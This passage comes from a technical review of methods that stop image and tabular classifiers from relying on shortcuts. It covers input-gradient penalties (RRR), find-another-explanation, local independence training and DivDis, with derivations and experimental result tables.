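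Decoy MNIST is a mild case of this. Ross and colleagues report a training accuracy of 99.6% with the grey squares and 98% for the same network on ordinary MNIST, so ignoring the squares should lower training accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. That loss is small compared with the harm from relying on the squares, which reduced test accuracy to 55%. But a developer who looked only at training accuracy would choose the network that relies on the squares.

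### Differentiating a gradient

Ordinary training computes the loss in a forward pass, then works backwards to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. RRR adds a step after the forward pass, working backwards to the inputs to obtain the input gradient and calculating the penalty from it. It then differentiates the total loss with respect to the weights, which requires working backwards through the input-gradient calculation as well.

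A network with one hidden layer shows what this last step does. Let neuron $j$ have weight $u_{jd}$ on input $d$ and weight $v_j$ on the output. If the neurons are ReLUs, the output's derivative with respect to a marked feature $d$ is

$$g_d = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} v_j\,u_{jd}$$

where a neuron is active if its sum is positive for the example in question. The derivative of the penalty $g_d^2$ with respect to $u_{jd}$ is $2g_dv_j$ for an active neuron and zero for an inactive one. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights through which the marked feature currently affects the output, including the output weights $v_j$. This calculation treats the set of active neurons as fixed, although it changes from one input to another, and for that reason the method works better with smoother neurons.

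The extra backward pass takes time and memory. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes, of a gradient penalty for image generators, that the program must keep the record of the gradient calculation so that it can differentiate it again. Input gradients take little computation, so an RRR step needs only a small multiple of the computation of an ordinary one. Bishop proposed in 1993 to penalise the network's second derivatives with respect to its inputs, which requires far more. According to Ross, it multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of input features, which exceeds 150,000 for ImageNet photographs.

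Adding up the log probabilities before differentiating also saves computation, because one backward pass gives the input gradient of only one number. *ROAD* (2026), another paper on image generators, penalises the gradients of all $n$ outputs of a network, which would take $n$ backward passes per image to compute exactly. Instead, it multiplies the outputs by random weights, adds them up and penalises the gradient of the sum, drawing new weights each time. The average of the squared gradients over these draws equals the full penalty. RRR gives every log probability a fixed weight of 1, so effects on different classes can cancel.

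Adding noise can avoid the need to differentiate a gradient. In the linear example, adding noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to $x_1$ changes the logit by $w_1$ times the noise, so the average squared change is $\sigma^2w_1^2$. This equals the explanation penalty with $a = \sigma^2$. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, apply this idea to neural networks. They first compress each image into a short list of numbers that ideally describe separate properties, such as colour and shape. During training, they add noise to these numbers, penalise any change in the classifier's output, and also require correct predictions from the noisy version. They prove that for small noise this is equivalent to penalising the classifier's gradient along the noisy dimensions, plus a term for curvature.

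Pal and colleagues' method needs no mask. They assume that shortcuts have the strongest correlations with the label, so they add the most noise to the dimensions that correlate most strongly with it. This assumption fails in the linear example, where both features correlate perfectly with the label and would receive equal noise. Choosing between fully redundant features would still require outside information, such as a mask.

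### Choosing the strength

Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by comparing validation accuracy, which is a poor guide if the validation data contain the same shortcut. When the shortcut predicts better than the intended rule, the comparison favours using no penalty.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. In their tests, accuracy without the shortcut was highest when the two terms were similar at the start of training. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, so the match can be rough. They reason that when the terms are balanced, training moves away from solutions that fit the labels but violate the mask.

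The right value of $\lambda_1$ depends on the data. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same network function has gradients 255 times smaller and squared gradients about 65,000 times smaller, so $\lambda_1$ must be about 65,000 times larger to have the same effect. The penalty also grows with the number of marked features and annotated examples. At the start of training, the factor $(1-2p)^2$ is also close to zero, which may help explain why a value as high as 1000 balanced the penalty against the main loss. The advice to balance the two terms therefore transfers more safely than the number itself. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* also describes this balance as the ratio of its gradient penalty to its main loss.

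Balancing the two terms is only a rule of thumb, because terms of equal size can still have very different effects on the weights, and their ratio changes during training. A few conflict examples would allow a more direct check, if someone can produce them.

If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the cross-entropy becomes negligible, and Ross and colleagues found that the network did no better than random guessing. The two-class formula suggests that this happens because a network that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every input has no penalty, and the cross-entropy is too small to move it from that state. On Decoy MNIST, they saw more erratic behaviour once the penalty was a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy.

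Ross describes another failure in a network with two input features and ten hidden neurons. Under a very strong gradient penalty, training drove the gradient to zero where it could, usually near the edges of the training data. Penalising second derivatives led to flatter, wider boundaries and more sensible behaviour, even when the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy. Penalising them is feasible for two features but not for images with thousands of features.

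### Sudden and gradual suppression

As the penalty grows, a shortcut may fade gradually or disappear at a definite point. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) use the physics of phase transitions to predict which will happen. They study penalties for *invariant learning*, which trains a model on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and discourages it from relying on features that behave differently across them. They did not test RRR, but part of their mathematics applies to it.

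Their simplest model has one feature $x$ and two weights, and its prediction is $uvx$. The product $uv$ measures how much the model uses the feature. Let $c$ be the strength of the feature's association with the label, $m$ the curvature of the prediction loss, $\mu$ the weight decay and $\gamma$ the degree to which the feature varies between environments. Wang and colleagues compare a *quadratic* penalty, $\tfrac12\lambda_2'\gamma u^2$, with a *quartic* one, $\tfrac12\lambda_4\gamma(uv)^2$. After training, the model's use of the feature is

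$$|uv| = \frac{\max\left(0,\; |c| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2'\gamma)}\right)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

The quadratic penalty reduces the numerator, which reaches zero at a finite strength. The quartic penalty only increases the denominator, so the result gets smaller without ever reaching zero. Putting the values from one of their experiments ($c = 0.5$, $m = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$, $\mu = 0.2$) into the formula gives:

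| Penalty strength | Use of the feature, quadratic penalty | Use of the feature, quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

The reason is that the quartic penalty shrinks much faster than the quadratic penalty as both weights approach zero. If $u$ and $v$ both equal 0.01, the benefit of using the feature and the quadratic penalty are both proportional to 0.0001, so a strong enough penalty can outweigh the benefit and keep the weights at zero. The quartic penalty is proportional to 0.00000001, which is too small to stop the weights from growing at first, so it can only limit how large they become.

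The input gradient of this model is $uv$, and its square has the same form as the quartic penalty. This suggests that RRR weakens a shortcut gradually, as in the linear example, rather than eliminating it once the penalty reaches a particular strength. This inference comes from a very small model, and the formula is exact only for squared error with two weights, although Wang and colleagues saw the same broad patterns in ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers.

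Suppressing the shortcut helps only if the model can still rely on another feature. Wang and colleagues trained models on data with one stable feature and one shortcut, then reversed the shortcut's association with the label at test time. Test performance improved only when the penalty left the stable feature intact. With a quadratic penalty, the model stops using each feature at a different penalty strength, so the useful range is strong enough to remove the shortcut but too weak to remove the stable feature.

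This range was narrower with less data. With 256 examples per environment, chance differences between environments made the stable feature look slightly unstable, and the penalty suppressed it earlier than with 8,192 examples. In RRR, a person uses a mask to choose which features to penalise, so a mask that mistakenly covers part of the wanted rule could cause the penalty to suppress that part too.

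An MNIST experiment shows how much this matters. The model had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. A bright marker in the top-left corner predicted the training labels better than the digit did, but at test time it indicated the wrong class. Wang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5, and with so many wrong labels, a model that recognized every digit would score about 0.75.

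| Training | Response to the marker | AUC for the true digit class | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit images in every environment | | | |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Matching average internal activity | 1% | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Different digit images in each environment | | | |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Fishr, strength 10⁶ | 15% | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Fishr, strength 10⁷ | 1% | 0.914 | 0.543 |

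When every environment had the same digit images, a penalty that matched the network's average internal activity nearly removed the marker's influence and brought test performance close to the maximum. Fishr is a different penalty, which makes the variability of the classifier's training gradients similar across environments. When the environments had different images, making Fishr ten times stronger cut the response to the marker (the average change in the logit when the marker appears) from 15% to 1% of the unpenalised network's response. However, the network also became worse at recognising digits, and its test performance did not improve.

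## Does the penalty make a model switch rules?

Ross and colleagues tested RRR with supplied masks on the toy colours, Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer. On Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer, the penalised networks stayed accurate on test data where the shortcut no longer worked, so they had evidently stopped depending on it. On the toy colours, the evidence that the network switched rules comes mainly from input gradients.

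All three experiments used the small network described in the previous section, usually with $\lambda_1 = 1000$. Ross and colleagues trained it in batches of 256 examples with Adam, a variant of SGD that scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients.

### From the corners to the top-middle pixels

Without a penalty, the toy network's large gradient components were in the corners every time. Ross and colleagues then masked the corners and trained the network again. With enough masked images and a high enough $\lambda_1$, the large components moved to the top-middle pixels. In their talk slides, Ross and colleagues call the top-middle rule "otherwise-unreachable" because ordinary training kept leading to the corners.

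Ross and colleagues also trained networks with many combinations of $\lambda_1$ and the number of masked images, to see how the change happens. For each network, they again measured how the large components were divided between the two regions. The shares shifted smoothly from one region to the other, and both regions had large components over a wide range of settings. They describe the networks in this range as hybrids of the two rules. The two-weight formula of Wang, He and Cui suggests such a gradual change for a penalty on the squared gradient.

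The shares pool the components from all 1,000 test images, so an even split could come from more than one kind of hybrid. Both regions could affect the output in every image, or the corners could matter in half the images and the top-middle pixels in the other half. These two kinds of hybrid might behave quite differently on conflict examples.

The range of hybrids is probably wider than these shares suggest, because the 0.67 cutoff can miss a weaker second rule. In the two-weight example from the previous section, a penalty of strength 0.1 leaves the shortcut with half the influence of the other feature, but the measure would give the shortcut a share of zero. A toy network whose large components are all in the top-middle pixels may likewise still be somewhat sensitive to the corners, and ordinary test accuracy would not reveal this.

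### How many masks a switch requires

Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the dataset (implying a total of about 20,000), to make the toy network switch rules. When they included masked images in every batch, 50 (about 0.2%) were enough.

A batch without masked images produces an ordinary training step, which can strengthen the corner rule again. The table shows how many masked images a batch of 256 would contain, given 20,000 images in total. Ross and colleagues don't state how many masked images they put in each batch, so the last row assumes they used all 50.

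| Masked images | How they enter the batches | Average number per batch | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | At random | 12.8 | Almost none |
| 50 | At random | 0.64 | 53% |
| 50 | All 50 in every batch | 50 | None |

When 50 masked images are sampled at random, more than half of the training steps have no explanation penalty, and the average penalty is a twentieth of what 1,000 masks would give. Putting all 50 in every batch makes the average penalty about four times as large as with 1,000 masks sampled at random, and 13 per batch would be enough to match the 1,000-mask average. Using fewer masks therefore does not mean that the network switched rules under a weaker penalty, because it trained on the same few masked images far more often.

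Raising $\lambda_1$ by a factor of 20 would also restore the average penalty for 50 masks at random, but it would probably work less well. Half the training steps would still have no penalty, and the rest would have a very large one. Adam responds to occasional large gradients by shrinking its updates to the affected weights, so occasional large penalties move these weights less than a steady penalty with the same average.

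In the toy data, applying the penalty to 50 images can change how a network treats thousands of others because the corners are the same four pixels in every image. A network of this kind always uses the same first-layer weights on those pixels, so shrinking the weights to reduce the penalty on 50 images also makes the output less sensitive to the corners of every other image. A shortcut that moves or changes appearance might require many more masks.

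The number of masks needed matters when a person has to mark each image separately, but not for the toy colours, where one mask fits every image. Ross and colleagues conclude from the toy result that developers could add masks to an existing project gradually, without much initial effort. In their experiments with Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer, they masked the shortcut in every training example, so those results provide no evidence for this.

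### Learning from fewer examples

A mask can also reduce how much data a network needs. Ross and colleagues trained networks on toy colour datasets of different sizes, without a mask and with each of four masks, and adjusted $\lambda_1$ at each size to keep the penalty and the cross-entropy balanced. The table lists the number of masked and unmasked values out of the 75 in each image.

| Pixels masked | Values masked | Values left free | Accuracy compared with no mask |
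|---|---|---|---|
| All except the corners | 63 | 12 | Much higher: 95% with fewer than 100 images |
| Top-middle | 9 | 66 | Higher |
| All except the top-middle | 66 | 9 | Higher |
| Corners | 12 | 63 | Lower until there are enough images |

Without a mask, the network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy. Masking everything except the corners reduced the data required by a factor of about 100.

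Much of this saving probably comes from excluding the 18 irrelevant pixels. In a small dataset, some of their colours will match the labels by chance. With 75 values per image, even a single flat boundary can usually separate 76 images into any two groups. A network can therefore fit a small training set perfectly without learning either real rule, and it will then do badly on new images. If it can use only the 12 corner values, it has far fewer accidental patterns to fit.

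Masking only the corners instead made accuracy lower than with no mask until the dataset reached a certain size. This fits Ross and colleagues' suggestion that the top-middle rule is harder to learn because its pattern comes in more forms.

The number of forms can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because masking everything except the top-middle pixels also leaves the network with only the harder rule, yet it raised accuracy. That mask also covers the 18 irrelevant pixels, so the network only has to learn how the three remaining pixels relate to the label. If only the corners are masked, the network must also find those three pixels among 21. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the harder rule and the irrelevant pixels together.

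People who want to use RRR to remove a shortcut can often name the feature that a model should ignore but cannot mark everything else that is irrelevant. Masking only the corners reproduces this situation. The penalty discourages the network from using the easy rule, but the network still needs enough data to learn the other one. The network that switched rules had about 20,000 images to learn from. With too few images, the same mask would produce a less accurate network, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the mask was a mistake.

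### Accuracy when the shortcut fails

For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues masked the grey square in every training image. The penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to 96%, the same accuracy the network reached on ordinary MNIST.

This is good evidence that the penalty changed the rule, because the squares in the test set have random shades, so most test images are conflict examples. If the shades come from the same ten values as in training, the square's shade matches the wrong digit in about 90% of the images, and a network that relied entirely on the square would be right only about 10% of the time.

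The unpenalised network's 55% accuracy suggests that it used both the square and the digit. A network would get the same score if it followed the square in 48% of the images and recognised the digit with 96% accuracy in the rest, since 0.48 × 10% + 0.52 × 96% is about 55%. The unpenalised network may well have weighed the two cues within each image instead. Ross and colleagues suggest that it did better than guessing partly because the shade rule is not very simple and the digits are not very complex.

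The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much the penalised network relied on the square. Accuracy would fall by about 0.86 percentage points for each 1% of test images in which the square determined the answer. If the penalised network's accuracy was within one point of 96%, the square determined the answer in at most slightly more than 1% of the images. The square could still have affected the network's confidence without changing its answers.

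A weakness in the formula is that a feature's effects on different classes can cancel out. If this happened in Decoy MNIST, it happened too rarely to keep accuracy noticeably below the level on ordinary digits.

For Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues masked the four iris measurements. They randomly split the 100 rows into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. They repeated this 350 times because each test set had only about 33 rows, so one mistake changed its accuracy by three percentage points. Removing the iris measurements from the test rows lowered average accuracy from 92% to 81% without the penalty, but made almost no difference with it.

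Ross and colleagues report that the penalised networks recovered the accuracy expected without a misleading rule, so the networks must have been using the tumour measurements. Equal accuracy alone would not show this, because a network that guesses is also unaffected by the loss of four measurements. This test is less demanding than Decoy MNIST because it contains no false cues.

In his thesis, Ross concludes from results like these that penalising gradients "actually changes why our model makes predictions". The accuracy figures support this for both confounded datasets, but the researchers had added the shortcuts themselves and knew exactly which features to mask. They also analysed newsgroup messages, where the misleading words occurred naturally, but reported no test with supplied masks on that data.

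### How far the toy result can be trusted

No comparable accuracy figure exists for the toy colours dataset, because every image satisfies both rules or neither. *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (2021), which reuses the dataset, also points this out.

The penalty acts directly on the gradients, so small corner gradients after training show that it did what the formula requires. They don't prove that the network would ignore a larger change to a corner.

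The large gradients at the top-middle pixels are more informative, because the penalty does not create them. Almost all of the largest remaining gradient components were in these pixels, compared with the 14% or so expected if they were scattered at random over the 63 unmasked values. If the network had still relied only on the corners and had merely become insensitive to small changes there, there would be no particular reason for the largest components to be in the top-middle pixels. The network had therefore very probably begun to use those pixels, although it may still have relied partly on the corners.

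In the experiments with smaller datasets, masking the corners lowered accuracy when data were scarce. Accuracy should not have dropped if the network could have kept using the corner rule in full while avoiding the penalty. A penalty of this kind doesn't always lower accuracy, since masking the top-middle pixels, a region of similar size, raised it. The drop is therefore indirect evidence that the penalty interfered with the corner rule, at least in small datasets. In larger ones, where accuracy recovered, the network might have learned the top-middle rule or found a way to use the corners with small gradients. Accuracy would be the same in either case.

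A test on conflict examples, where the rules disagree, could settle whether the penalty makes a model switch rules. Two of the original researchers later used such a test on other data. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) trained models only on points where several rules agreed. They then compared the models' predictions with each rule across the whole range of possible inputs, including conflict examples.

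One dataset had eight coordinates and four redundant rules, each based on a different pair of coordinates. A model that had learned just one rule would agree with it almost everywhere, but none of the four standard models in the table did. Ordinary neural networks also learned combinations of the rules.

| Model | Training accuracy | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 49% |
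| Decision tree | 100% | 57% | 77% | 54% | 57% |
| Random forest | 100% | 67% | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 47% | 55% | 59% | 65% |

The figures show how much a conflict test can reveal about models that look almost identical on their training data. But these models had no explanation penalty, so we can't tell from them whether RRR makes a network switch rules.

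## Can the other rule be found without knowing what to penalise?

Masking the corners of the toy colour images requires knowing that the corners are the shortcut. Often nobody knows which rule a network will learn, or which one is right. For these cases, Ross and colleagues proposed *find-another-explanation*, which builds masks from the gradients of earlier networks and produces a series of networks for an expert to compare.

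### Penalising the previous explanation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradient for every training example. In each example, mark the largest components, using the 0.67 cutoff described earlier.
3. Train another network with the RRR penalty on the marked components.
4. Mark the new network's largest components, add these marks to the old ones, and return to step 3.

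If $A_i$ is the mask for network $f_i$ and $M_{0.67}$ is the marking rule in step 2, then $A_0 = 0$ and

$$A_{i+1} = A_i \cup M_{0.67}[\nabla_x f_i]$$

Because the marks accumulate, the third network incurs a penalty for using either the first network's features or the second's.

Ross and colleagues take it as a sign to stop when accuracy falls, or when the explanations no longer change or change only after a large increase in $\lambda_1$. They suggest that the number of accurate networks found by then roughly measures how redundant the dataset is.

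On the toy colours, the first network had large gradients in the corners, and the second, trained with $\lambda_1 = 1000$, had them in the top-middle pixels. Ross and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ to a million for the third network, but its gradients were noisy and it did no better than guessing. The procedure therefore found two accurate networks, the same as the number of rules in the dataset.

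The third network's low accuracy is weak evidence that no other rule exists, because too large a $\lambda_1$ can by itself reduce a network to guessing. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the explanations. A useful control would apply the same penalty to an equally large set of irrelevant pixels. If that network also guessed, the cause would be the penalty's strength.

The second network's change of rule is surprising because each image's mask covered only about two to four of the 12 corner values, so the network might have used the others. Perhaps it didn't because the mask covered different corner values in different images, while the network applies the same first-layer weights to all images.

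### Results on the other datasets

In Iris-Cancer, the first network relied on the iris measurements and had high training accuracy but low test accuracy. Later networks, trained without anyone specifying that these measurements were misleading, had smaller gradients for them, lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy.

In Decoy MNIST, a single round of marking and retraining restored the accuracy the network reached on ordinary digits. In later rounds, the gradients followed the digits' distinctive strokes more closely. By the last round, however, some networks had started using the grey squares again. The masks probably covered much of the digits too by then, so avoiding the squares no longer reduced the penalty much. Someone who kept only the last network could therefore be left with one that uses the original shortcut.

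The results were less clear for the newsgroup messages. The words that the networks associated with atheism and Christianity changed from round to round and mostly remained sensible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. With 5,000 word features, a network can probably fit the training messages using words that match the labels by chance. A count of redundant rules should therefore include only networks that also do well on held-out data.

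Even then, the count may be too high. A network, like a person, may be able to recognise a 7 with a few of its pixels missing. Masking the most important pixels could then produce several accurate networks that all recognise the shape of the digit, each from different pixels. Counting these networks would count the same rule several times, once for each set of pixels it was learned from.

### Training the models together

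The count can also be too low. In his thesis, Ross returns to the two classes of points in the top-right and bottom-left quarters of a plane. The first network learns a diagonal boundary, so both gradient components are large everywhere and step 2 marks both. The next network is then penalised equally on all its inputs, so the penalty favours neither coordinate. The procedure stops after finding one network, although a vertical or a horizontal boundary would also separate the classes perfectly. The 2017 paper claimed that the procedure has covered the space of possible models when it stops, but in the thesis Ross writes only that it "may have".

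Find-another-explanation thus works best when the first network largely ignores the other rule, as it did on the toy colours. To handle the other cases, Ross trained the networks at the same time and penalised them for having similar gradients. In their 2018 paper on diverse rules, Ross and colleagues developed this into *local independence training*. For models $f_1, \dots, f_M$, it minimises

$$\sum_{m} \text{CE}(f_m) + \lambda \sum_{\ell < m} \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_\ell(x), \nabla_x f_m(x)\big)\right]$$

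where CE is the cross-entropy, $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training inputs, and

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The squared cosine is 0 when two gradients are perpendicular and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. Adding a little random noise to an input changes both models' outputs, and the correlation between those changes equals the cosine of the angle between the models' gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, the changes are statistically independent, which is where the name comes from.

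On Ross's data points, the two networks learned a vertical and a horizontal boundary. The penalty requires only that the boundaries be perpendicular, so the data must have determined their orientation. If two perpendicular lines are tilted, one of them slopes upwards and cuts through at least one of the classes.

In the earlier two-weight example, where both features equal the label in every training example, the training data don't determine which pair of perpendicular models is found. The weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) are perpendicular, but so are (3, 1) and (−2, 6), since 3 × (−2) + 1 × 6 = 0. All four models fit the training data equally well because each model's weights sum to 4. Weight decay favours the first pair, which separates the features, because its squared weights add up to 32, compared with 50 for the second. With a single model, weight decay instead favoured using both features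 equally.

In their 2018 paper, Ross and colleagues tested the method on the eight-coordinate dataset with four redundant rules, where standard models had learned mixtures of the rules. They trained four networks together and gave them the same test on conflict examples. The networks matched the rules closely. This is stronger evidence of different rules than the toy colour results, because it concerns the networks' answers as well as their gradients.

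Ross and colleagues knew in advance that this dataset had four rules. When the number of rules is unknown, they suggest adding models until training accuracy falls, which in their experience happens before the gradients become similar again. The number of features limits how many models can be added this way, since a $D$-dimensional space has at most $D$ mutually perpendicular directions.

### Locally independent ensembles

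An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several models, which helps only if they make different mistakes. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) applied local independence training to five standard datasets. One test split each dataset at random. In the other, the networks were trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and tested on examples from the outer half. The table compares the AUC of locally independent ensembles with that of ensembles whose networks differed only in their random starting weights.

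| Dataset | Random split, ordinary | Random split, independent | Outer half, ordinary | Outer half, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain comes from two datasets, and the gain is larger on unfamiliar examples. Ross and colleagues used examples from the outer half to choose the penalty strength and the number of models, so these results assume access to some labelled data of the new kind. They chose the size of the ordinary ensembles in the same way.

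The penalty also helped more when there was less training data. On the task of predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, it raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training examples. With the full dataset of more than a million visits, AUC was 0.750 with or without the penalty, and the selection process chose the weakest penalty available. Ross and colleagues suggest that small or unusually selected datasets leave more room for different rules.

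Ordinary networks associated high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused the doctors who looked at them. These networks also used other signs of kidney failure, such as urea in the blood. When Ross and colleagues trained the models to be independent, one of them associated high creatinine with a higher risk, as the doctors expected. Comparing the models showed that several measurements carried much the same information.

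### Different gradients, same rule

Perpendicular gradients do not guarantee different rules. Suppose the feature $x_2$ is zero in every image, like a border pixel that is always black. The models $f = x_1 + x_2$ and $g = x_1 - x_2$ have perpendicular gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), but give the same answer for every image.

Ross and colleagues saw this happen with networks trained on handwritten digits, which met the requirement by having very large gradients on pixels that never change. They also describe a failure in which the models divide the image between them, each using alternate pixels. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so these models can all recognise the same shape even though their gradients are perpendicular.

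Their remedy is to compress each image into a short list of numbers and apply the penalty to those numbers. They tried it on images of simple shapes in which size, horizontal position and vertical position each predicted the label. The method separated the two position rules almost perfectly but had more difficulty with size, because the compression had mixed size with position. The remedy depends on how well the compressed numbers separate the properties behind the rules.

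Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used a similar penalty with many more models. For each pair of models, they penalised the dot product of the gradients at the training examples. They mainly tested this on the four-block collage dataset, in which ordinary networks rely on the handwritten digit. Networks still relied on the digit when 32 were started from different random weights, and when they were trained with a uniform gradient penalty. In every set of 32 trained with the dot-product penalty, each of the four blocks was used by at least one network. A typical network did well on only one of the four test sets, so the networks had learned different rules and not just different gradients.

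### Making models disagree

A more direct way to separate rules is to compare the models' answers on conflict examples, which don't need labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, which uses labelled training data and unlabelled images from the setting where the model will work. The network has several output layers, or heads, on top of shared earlier layers. Each head must predict the training labels correctly, while a penalty makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images statistically independent.

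The penalty is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions $a$ and $b$, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I(a; b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Lee and colleagues give the example of training images of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head could learn the animal and the other the background. Suppose the unlabelled images show both animals on both backgrounds, in equal numbers. The table gives the mutual information for several pairs of rules that all fit the training data perfectly.

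| First head | Second head | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal | 1.00 |
| Animal | "Camel" only if animal and background both indicate it | 0.31 |
| "Camel" if either indicates it | "Camel" only if both indicate it | 0.12 |
| Animal | Background | 0 |

The penalty therefore favours the two pure rules over combinations of them. Rewarding disagreement would not do this because, as Lee and colleagues point out, two heads that always gave opposite answers on the unlabelled images would disagree completely while using the same features. Mutual information is as high for such a pair as for two identical heads, so the penalty discourages both.

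The method depends on conflict examples among the unlabelled images. If these images also showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, accurate heads would have to agree on all of them, and the penalty could only make the heads less accurate.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed every training image in which bird and background didn't match. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background the model handles worst, was 7% for an ordinary network and 82% for DivDis. On MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis reached over 75% in a test where only the photograph determined the correct answer, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

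When the training data already contain some conflict examples, other methods may work better. JTT trains a second network with extra weight on the examples a first network got wrong. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 81% and DivDis had 55%. But JTT needed group labels for tuning to reach 81%. Its developers reported that it fell to 41% when they tuned it on average accuracy instead. DivDis stayed at 55%.

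The next table compares DivDis with the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues on the collages. Each figure is the accuracy of the best model in the collection for that block, so the figures in one row may come from different models.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
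| Gradient penalty, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

With only four heads, DivDis nearly matches the larger collections, but its unlabelled collages included conflict examples, which the gradient penalty did not use. When Lee and colleagues doubled the height and width of the images, their version of the gradient penalty found only the digit. DivDis still found the house number and the clothing, though it barely beat guessing on the photograph. A penalty on predictions doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, so it may be easier to use with large images.

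DivDis also did better on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Its accuracy was 90.4%, against 82.5% for the method in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a later paper by Teney and two co-authors. In chest X-rays, a model can take a shortcut and diagnose a collapsed lung by detecting the drain used to treat it. DivDis raised AUC for patients without a drain only from 0.717 to 0.737.

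### Choosing a model

None of these methods determines which rule is right. Teney and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of activities, such as climbing, where the place also predicts the label. The same photographs and labels could equally belong to a task of recognising places.

| Method | What it needs for training | What can guide the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Find-another-explanation | Labelled training data | An expert who inspects the explanations |
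| Local independence training | Labelled training data and a number of models | An expert, or labelled data from the new setting |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | Labelled training data and often dozens of models | Labelled data from the new setting, or an expert |
| DivDis | Labelled training data and unlabelled conflict examples | A few labels, or an expert |

Choosing between the heads can take little extra information. DivDis asks a person to label the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, the correct label for one image of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. One label sufficed on MNIST-CIFAR, and Lee and colleagues used 16 in most of their other experiments. They also suggest looking at Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted the digit for one head and the photograph for the other.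 This requires no new labels but depends on the maps being accurate.

A mask requires a person to guess at the start what a network might misuse. With these methods, the person can wait and choose between rules that networks have learned. However, many published results hold only if the person chooses perfectly. On the activity photographs, for example, the gradient penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 networks from 64.9% to 67.1%, but Teney and colleagues used accuracy on the test set to pick that network.

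Choosing well also helps little if no single model contains the wanted rule. Teney and colleagues warn that a model may combine the wanted rule with a shortcut if too few models are trained, and that several models may each learn only part of the rule if too many are. In the second case, someone who wants a network to recognise birds by shape might have to choose between one that uses the beak and one that uses the wings.

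## What do influence functions add?

The input gradient contains no information about how training produced a network's weights. Shao and colleagues wanted a penalty that takes training into account, so they built one from the *influence function*, which estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were different. They called the method "right for better reasons" (RBR).

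### Altering a training example

Statisticians developed influence functions to measure how much a single data point affects an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to explain the predictions of neural networks. If someone tints one pixel of one training image and retrains the network, the new weights will differ slightly from the old ones. Measuring this difference for every value in the toy colour dataset, which has about 20,000 images of 75 values each, would mean training 1.5 million networks. An influence function estimates each difference from the original network alone.

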